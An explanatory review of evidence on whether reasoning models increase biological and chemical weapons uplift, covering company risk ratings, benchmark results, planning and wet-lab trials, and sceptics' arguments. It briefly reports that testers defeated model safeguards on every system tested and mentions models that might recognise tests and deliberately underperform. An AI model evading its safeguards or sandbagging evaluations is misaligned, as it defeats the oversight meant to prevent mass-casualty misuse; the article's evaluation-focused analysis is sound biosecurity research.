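# Have reasoning models meaningfully raised biological and chemical weapons uplift risk?

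## What uplift means and how the AI companies' ratings rose

Biological and chemical weapons uplift is how much more able a person is to make or use such weapons with an AI model than without one. The largest AI companies test their models for uplift and publish a rating. If the rating is high enough, their own policies require them to add safeguards before releasing the model to the public. These safeguards are refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop the model from giving dangerous help. The ratings have risen since September 2024, and reasoning models replaced older chatbots over the same period. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem in written steps before it answers.

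Researchers disagree about what the rise in ratings means. The companies point to tests in which models match experts on hard biology questions and help people with little training write better plans. Critics answer that these tests are written exercises and do not show that models help people in a laboratory. To judge between them, readers need some idea of what a company is claiming when it raises a rating, starting with how uplift is calculated.

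### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model that knows a great deal of biology gives no uplift to someone who could have found and used the same facts anyway. Researchers often express uplift as the success rate of people with the model divided by the success rate of people with only the internet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that the internet is used for comparison because it is the easiest alternative to reach.

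A ratio alone can mislead because it doesn't show how many more people would succeed. Suppose (the numbers here are invented) that 1 in 1,000 untrained people would succeed at some dangerous task with the internet, and 4 in 1,000 with a model. The ratio is 4, but the success rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. On an easier task, 40% might succeed with the internet and 60% with the model. The ratio is then only 1.5, but the success rate rises by 20 percentage points.

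A small absolute increase can still be dangerous. Three extra successes per thousand attempts would matter a great deal if many people tried and each success could kill thousands. Testing a model cannot show how many people would try.

Weapons work is also a chain of steps, so modest help at each one can greatly increase the overall chance of success. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the processes that worry the company as prone to failure, with one or more bottlenecks. If a beginner has a 50% chance at each of five steps, the chance of finishing is about 3%. Raising each step to 70% makes it 17%, more than five times as high. But suppose one of the five is a hands-on step at which beginners succeed once in a hundred tries, and the model doesn't help with it. The same improvement in the other four steps then raises the overall chance from about 6 in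 10,000 to about 24 in 10,000, which is still nearly four times as high, but almost everyone fails. Much of the argument over uplift is about whether such a step exists and whether written advice can help people get past it. The step would require what biologists call tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

The companies also differ on what "without the model" means. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 uses what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. All three baselines are fixed, so a new model can cross a threshold even if it adds nothing to what last year's models offered. The ratings therefore do not measure marginal risk,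 which is the risk a model adds beyond existing models and public sources.

### OpenAI's "medium" for o1

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It rated the model "medium" for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risk, up from "low" for GPT-4o, released a few months earlier, because o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and did so better than a search engine. The next level, "high", meant that a model could enable someone with only basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI's policy required no special measures for a model rated medium, but it barred the release of one rated high until safeguards had brought the risk back down.

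OpenAI argued that the risk was no higher than medium because creating such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. It was developing a test of this with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but released o1-preview before the test was complete. In the meantime, it relied on three multiple-choice tests.

Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed those tests the following month and argued that they could not support the conclusion. In his view, a test rules out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it.

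- On spotting errors in laboratory procedures, the final o1-preview scored 81%. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79%, so this was no failure.
- On obscure practical know-how that published papers leave out, a near-final version scored 69% and GPT-4o 67%. OpenAI published no expert score, which left outsiders unable to say whether 69% was good or bad.
- On planning multi-step work with DNA, the near-final version scored 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. Here there was a real gap. But the test's makers had designed it to gauge help for professional biologists, and the experts had specialist software that the model lacked.

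Righetti also pointed out that a person and a model together can do better than the model alone. OpenAI had reported that novices raised their scores on long written questions about biological threats from 20–30% to 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. A month later, it reported that GPT-4o alone scored about zero on similar questions, although OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading.

He could not tell whether o1-preview belonged at "high", and he was unsure whether OpenAI could. His complaint was that evidence was missing, so OpenAI may still have guessed right. But he had identified a choice every company would soon face, between leaning toward a higher or lower rating when the tests cannot settle the matter.

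### New thresholds and the first precautionary ratings

OpenAI rewrote its scale in April 2025. A model now reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background, though other companies and studies define the term differently. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human help once connected to tools and equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and tighter security around the model. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough. The company is concerned with harms that would kill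 or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

In the same document, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology, but that it expected this to change soon. It also said that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, because they brought new capabilities with less training than before.

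Anthropic moved first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires these protections once a model could substantially help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests, and the company could no longer rule it out. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown they were necessary, partly to get practice in running them. It reserved the right to remove them if further testing put the model below the threshold.

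So "ASL-3" names a set of precautions and does not mean that Opus 4 was found to be able to help an amateur build a weapon. The most direct evidence behind the decision to apply them came from a planning trial, an experiment in which people write plans but do no laboratory work.

### The Claude Opus 4 planning trial

Anthropic recruited outside participants in groups of 8 to 10 and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed and could turn on its extended reasoning and research tools. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps a real attempt would involve.

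The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which gave ratios of 1.70 and 2.53 relative to the internet-only group. The ratio for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 in an earlier round that Deloitte regraded. These ratios compare marks for written plans, so a plan with two and a half times the marks is not necessarily two and a half times as likely to work.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 passed narrowly, and the company judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable because the ratio was so uncertain. The control group's 25% score had a published margin of 13 points either way, and moving it across that range, with everything else fixed, takes the ratio from about 1.7 to above 5. No model could have reached the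 upper threshold in this trial, because with the control group at 25%, even flawless plans would have produced a ratio of only 4.

Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained critical failures. Anthropic reported that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer of them than internet-only plans. It conceded that text-based trials are imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. The trial also did not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the people using Opus 4 had a stronger model, longer reasoning and better search all at once.

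The rest of the evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where a score below 0.5 would have ruled out ASL-3 and one above 0.8 would have counted as reaching it. It beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, but so had Sonnet 3.7. It outdid experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. After three days of probing, Deloitte's biosecurity staff saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. The decision understandably drew scrutiny, including from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how Anthropic had arrived at it.

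Chemical weapons barely figure in these assessments. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single rating, so a "High" mostly reflects its judgement about biology, because it prioritises biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both. Its reason is that biological threats could do more harm.

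### OpenAI and Google face the same choice

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a relative of its reasoning model o3 that can also browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Ten months earlier, when its tests were also inconclusive, OpenAI had kept the lower rating. The models had certainly improved in between, but some of the rise in the ratings comes from this shift in the burden of proof.

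*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus among developers on a "non-expert uplift" threshold. A model crosses it when it gives people without specialist training the knowledge and troubleshooting help they lack.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's "critical capability level" for CBRN if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company also sets a lower alert threshold, which serves as an early warning that a model may be getting close to that level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model, was the first to reach the alert threshold. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical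 level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

In September 2025, Google revised its framework, which had looked mainly at capability in isolation, to weigh likely real-world harm more directly. Two months later it found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, even though the model scored higher than Deep Think on planning DNA work and showed no significant change on virology troubleshooting. The warning went away because Google had changed how it judged risk. The change may well have been an improvement, since Google's testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and seldom gave enough detail to act on. Outside testers thought it saved time for technically trained users but had minimal and sometimes negative value for less trained ones. Google still kept its extra safeguards.

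In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level, for uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. It acknowledged in the same document that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science of assessing these risks is still developing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model against the tracked and critical levels separately. It also addresses a newer concern, that a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

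### Anthropic's ratings in late 2026

Anthropic has since split its threshold in two, with a lower one for existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not reached the higher one.

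## The case that reasoning models have raised the risk

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is one of the main proponents of the view that AI has made biological attacks more likely. He set out the argument in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), a presentation to California legislators five days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Biological expertise used to require years of training or the help of a willing expert. Language models increasingly offer what Esvelt calls "expert-equivalent advice", which reduces the knowledge and skill needed for an attack, so more people can attempt what only a few could before. The argument doesn't require models to discover anything new.

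The size of that group matters because, as the AI news site Transformer pointed out in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to carry out a biological attack have rarely had the expertise and resources to do it. If a model supplies the expertise, this accidental protection gets weaker.

Esvelt did not think models had got that far in May 2025. He told the legislators that models could give most malicious actors only limited help because they sometimes gave bad or misleading answers and few users knew enough to notice. If progress kept its pace, he expected substantial uplift in one to three years, which means between May 2026 and May 2028. Dozens of experts have since told the New York Times that AI is one of several technologies that have meaningfully increased the risk by increasing the number of people who could cause harm, according to the newspaper's story, carried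 by The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

AI models could raise the risk even though the information was already on the internet. Jasper Götting, a virologist at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, told Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is starkly different from "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces yourself. That is plausible, but it needs evidence that the synthesised answers are good, and much of the existing evidence comes from SecureBio.

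### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the troubleshooting benchmark that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4, did the most to change minds. SecureBio built it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Chow reported in TIME (*Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*) that they consulted virologists to write problems that require practical experience.

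Each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking out all the true ones. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human experts had 15 to 30 minutes for a question they had not seen before and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

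The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from the areas they said they knew best. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 beat 94% of them on those questions in 2025. The podcast host Rob Wiblin puts the scores at 45% for leading models and 22% for the virologists.

The 22% score understates how often virologists get their own work right, because the test gives no credit for a nearly right answer, and in a real laboratory an expert can ask a colleague or try something and see what happens. o3 beat the virologists under exam conditions, which is still remarkable because the questions cover the kind of know-how that people used to think a model could not learn from text.

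Scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI's model scored about 61% on VCT before its release in November 2026, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored about the same on a new version of the test that leaves less room for shortcuts. These figures exclude questions the model refused to answer and come from a variant with some of its safeguards switched off, so they overstate what an ordinary user would get from the model.

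The same report found no sudden jump. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher on VCT than GPT-6 Astra, improved modestly on a test about handling human pathogens, and did worse on two others. One of those was World Class Biology, a set of very hard problems on which experts score under 15%. SecureBio wrote it partly because models were nearing the maximum scores on older tests. Bryce Cai of SecureBio described many of those older tests as pretty much saturated in his talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

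Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group until 2026, argues more broadly in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, because scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. Götting's explanation is that people call knowledge "tacit" when they need years of experience to connect scattered facts and hold them all in their heads, which a model can do. This could well be true of troubleshooting advice but not of manual skill, as critics of the uplift claim point out.

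### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

Reasoning training doesn't explain the whole gain, because models passed the experts before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first outscored biologists with PhDs on open-ended biology questions at the start of 2024, and first outscored experts at troubleshooting in the middle of that year.

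The lead has grown much larger since then. By late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts on the biology questions and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting. Experts scored 44% on troubleshooting, so the best models scored a little over 80%. The institute first saw models write workable laboratory protocols in late 2024 and beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs in mid-2025. Both milestones fall in the reasoning era, but timing alone can't show that reasoning caused them.

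A better comparison is between a reasoning model and the standard version of the same model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared several models this way on a benchmark of errors in biology protocols, and found that the reasoning versions often did better. The comparison is still imperfect, because a reasoning version has had extra training and spends more computation on each answer. The benefit also varies. On OpenAI's own test of obscure practical know-how, o1-preview scored only two points higher than GPT-4o.

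Reasoning probably matters more for long tasks than for quiz questions. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says in its foreword that new training techniques let systems reason step by step and work on their own for longer, and it links these advances to new challenges in biological risk. The UK institute thinks better reasoning and better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools) are probably adding to each other's effects.

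So general progress had already taken models past experts on written questions before reasoning training arrived. Reasoning training then helped widen the lead, but nobody has cleanly measured by how much. How much of the gain came from reasoning training matters for assessing reasoning models in particular, but it hardly matters for Esvelt's argument, since a would-be attacker benefits from both.

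### The Scale AI and SecureBio planning trial

A model that outscores experts gives no uplift if its users can't get the right answer out of it. Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, tested whether novices could, in a trial run entirely on computers. They defined novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments.

Ten participants with backgrounds such as English literature, film and psychology worked through written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without models. Those with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

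The eight task sets were:

- VCT and three other SecureBio tests, covering human pathogens, standard molecular biology and the very hard World Class Biology problems;
- LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research skills such as interpreting figures and DNA sequences;
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields;
- the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or ABC-Bench, which includes writing code for simulated laboratory equipment;
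- a long virology design task, which could take up to 13 hours.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That interval is for an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. The effect is large by either measure, but novices with models still got most questions wrong.

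With models, the novices' score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on VCT, where experts using the internet scored 22.2%, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the human pathogens test, where experts scored 31.0%. Experts still did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score. But the comparison favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each of these questions, while the experts had half an hour at most. The written results also come from just ten people, some of whom may have been unusually good with chatbots, since the participants included people with experience of testing models.

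Models didn't help on the long virology task. Novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the part of the job where models help most, finding the right source. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding sources.

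Surprisingly, models working alone often outscored novices who used them. In molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices with models did better than models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, but that result is hard to trust because some participants had found the questions online.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not using the models as well as they could have. If so, the trial understates the danger, because users will improve. But the result also supports Esvelt's remark that few users can tell good advice from bad. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Such overconfidence would be a problem in a project where one undetected mistake can ruin weeks of work.

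Safeguards made little difference. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble getting past them. These were mid-2025 models, and the UK institute has found that protections against biological misuse improved greatly in some systems. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat the protections on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. They have defeated the protections on every system they have tested, and open-weight models remain much harder to protect.

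### Agents that run biological software

A newer part of the case concerns biological design software. Researchers used to divide the risk in two. Language models would "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge, and specialised biological AI models, trained on data such as protein structures or genomes, would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design agents more dangerous than those found in nature. Novices seemed unable to operate the specialised models.

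Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that this division is breaking down. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs to complete a long task. It can run a biological model for someone who doesn't know how, modify one, or help build a new one. In their case study, an AI engineer with no background in biology used an agent to adapt an existing biological model in a weekend, work that had earlier taken an expert several weeks.

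Righetti and colleagues note limits to this evidence. The engineer had help from code that became public only after the expert's work, and the improvement on fresh data was not statistically significant. They judge that the modified model adds little risk, since other public tools already outperform it. They also think that a shortage of good data may limit the development of dangerous models, however capable agents are. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, would cost perhaps $50,000 to train on modern hardware, but the data behind it took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to collect.

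SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests a more basic ability, whether an agent can carry out individual technical steps in handling DNA. Leading models matched or beat biologists with PhDs, who averaged 24%. In one laboratory test, a robot following a model's protocol assembled DNA. This evidence goes beyond written answers, but because a robot did the handling, we can infer little from it about how a novice would perform at a bench.

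Several policy organisations have taken up the concern, mostly by asking who should have access to biological tools.

- Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, told Transformer that he expected people to send biology questions to agents, which would then call on a whole suite of specialised tools.
- The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, wants developers to reserve the riskier tools for verified users.
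- Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called with colleagues in a 2024 paper for US federal oversight of the most concerning biological models, including reviews before release, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

None of these proposals depends on AI having already crossed dangerous thresholds. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND, whose team has studied how AI agents might lower the expertise needed for a weapon, told Owens (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

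### What government and international assessments add

The UK institute also ran a planning trial, in which people without scientific training wrote protocols for a virology procedure. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those using only the internet. Graders marked the protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing. The institute then had some protocols tried in a laboratory to validate the scale. This trial is a stronger test than a quiz because it measures whether people can write a coherent plan from start to finish.

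The institute also found tasks that models could not do. They could search online databases for DNA sequences, but struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Some put the pieces in the wrong order. However, the institute only tested models released by October 2025, and newer ones may be able to do these tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) accepts much of the case about knowledge, finding that models match or exceed experts on many relevant benchmarks and can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. But it calls the evidence on actual uplift mixed. The need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures may still stop novices, and there is little research on how much chat interfaces help beginners use biological tools. The report also notes that chemical risks have been tested less than biological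 ones, so most of the case for concern is about biology.

The report is too generous in citing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial as a "real-world uplift study", because the participants only wrote plans. Most of the evidence for raised risk likewise doesn't show a novice succeeding at the physical work. VCT tests advice, Zhang and colleagues tested answers and code, and the UK institute's figure of 4.7 is for written protocols.

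The one partial exception comes from the UK institute, which states that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and describes no comparison group, so readers can't tell how many would have managed without the model. More persistent participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder. SecureBio wrote in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question", and its AI group has since begun studying uplift in the laboratory.

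## The case that real-world uplift has not been shown

Most sceptics accept that models score well on biology tests, but they argue that instructions were never the main obstacle. Published procedures for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, yet biological attacks have stayed rare. Sceptics say this is because the work takes hands-on skill, suitable materials and equipment, and many failed attempts, and that a model does little to help with any of these by explaining the instructions better than a search engine.

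Some sceptics add that few people want to make biological or chemical weapons. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, and Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them. That is more reassuring about trained biologists than about people who have the motive and lack only the skills.

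### What instructions leave out

Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn much as plumbers and surgeons do, by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. A written procedure may call for gentle handling of a liquid, but how gentle depends on the molecule, the volume and the tool, and an experienced researcher judges it by feel. A beginner who gets it wrong ruins the sample and may not find out why for weeks.

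Olvera's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop and harmed nobody, after making mistakes at several stages. A reader who has worked with DNA replied under the essay that the cult was freakishly incompetent, and that basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of the handling Olvera describes.

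Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* how Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory still needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three additional years of experiments.

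She argues that some skill is unconscious, so the person who has it cannot write it down, and that some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. In her view, a model's troubleshooting advice doesn't solve this, because a beginner can't tell whether the advice is right and, even when it is, lacks the skill to carry it out. She also points out that turning a biological agent into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different expertise.

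The Soviet factory was part of a state programme, so the five years it took are a poor guide to what a small group would need. But its staff still got stuck despite having samples, equipment and full instructions.

### The reply that skill can be put into words

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety tests create a false sense of security by treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. They propose breaking tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or working out why a step failed, and asking whether a model can put each one into words. They think models often can.

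Brent and McKelvey's main example is the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who had no real scientific training, taught himself difficult chemistry from online sources and built a bomb. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, summarises the case in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). Breivik's notes show him dealing with practical constraints and repeatedly troubleshooting unexpected problems, which sceptics say beginners can't do without a mentor. Brent and McKelvey consider his procedures more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also questioned three non-reasoning models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance through a demanding virology task.

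The Breivik case weakens the claim that the necessary skills can be learned only through apprenticeship. It is much weaker evidence of *uplift*, because he had no AI model. If a determined amateur can get that far with the internet, amateurs can do more without AI than sceptics suppose, and a model has less to add. The case is also a single example from chemistry, chosen because he succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect the models to give accurate written guidance, but she would still want to see a beginner use it.

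### Two early planning trials

The first two controlled trials tested only plans and information, and both predate reasoning models. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), RAND had 15 teams play malicious groups planning an attack. Twelve teams had three members each, usually including someone with biology experience, and worked through one of four scenarios. The other three teams had different backgrounds. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eleven also had one of two language models from summer 2023.

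Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans on a nine-point scale for biological and operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores so that a plan could not rate well on the strength of only one. It found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans written with and without a model. All the plans scored between "untenable" and "problematic", according to the summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*.

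The trial had only four internet-only teams, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the researchers on each team probably mattered much more than access to a model. They also said they had not measured how far models were from being useful. RAND nonetheless announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) thought this claim might overstate a result about planning.

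OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with GPT-4. Fifty biologists with PhDs and fifty students answered questions about creating a biological threat, with or without the model. Those with the model scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

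Anyone who tests many outcomes will probably find a "significant" one by chance, so OpenAI required stronger evidence for each. Critics later objected that this correction was too strict and could hide a real gain among the experts. The correction is a standard way to prevent false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a real danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

### What critics say about the tests

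*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed these trials and two other studies, and concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk. One of the two others, a 2023 classroom exercise, had no internet-only group. In the other, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to judge the result. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024, and Deloitte staff graded the Claude Opus 4 plans the following year.

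Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study the whole process from intention to release, because getting information is only an early step. They cite estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Esvelt, one of their sources for that figure, sees the small number as a reason to worry about models that could increase it.

That conclusion was a fair reading of the evidence in December 2024, but the evidence was thin. A few small trials without a significant result can't establish that there is no effect, and none of them tested a reasoning model.

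In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed AI companies' own testing for biological risk. Of eight developers, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for it. For the companies that did publish, Ho and Berg found that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret. One common benchmark asks models to spot errors that its makers inserted into public procedures, but a real attacker could read the correct version. None of the tests properly covered hands-on skill or access to a working laboratory.

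Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, because the danger was still plausible given the test results. They also suspected that sceptics exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, since virologists discussing the risks don't describe it as a bigger obstacle than others.

Newer benchmarks have only partly fixed the problem. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer show what new models can do. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are, in theory, relevant to real risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) announced a long review in September that also focuses on the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk. Turner had argued earlier that what matters is what a person can do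 in the lab, including all the small decisions that papers leave out of their methods sections.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, tested that in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices, defined as people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

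Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no scientific instructions. They had to find their own procedures and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, all without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so those classifiers can't explain the result. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

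Three of the five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core sequence, done with harmless materials, that stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. The figures below for each task are from Active Site, and the result for the core sequence is from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
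| Cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which was chosen in advance. Four people with models finished the core sequence, compared with five without them (P = 0.759). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the model group about three times in four.

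The closest thing to a clear benefit was in cell culture, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Its higher success rate just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rate was significant (80% vs. 63%), but excluding those who attended fewer makes the two groups less comparable.

The model group also got further within the tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps come in sequence, so a group that gets more people through the early ones will tend to stay ahead later, which makes this weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Still, they estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

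### Why a moderate effect is still possible

The trial had only nine successes among 153 people, which is very little evidence. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

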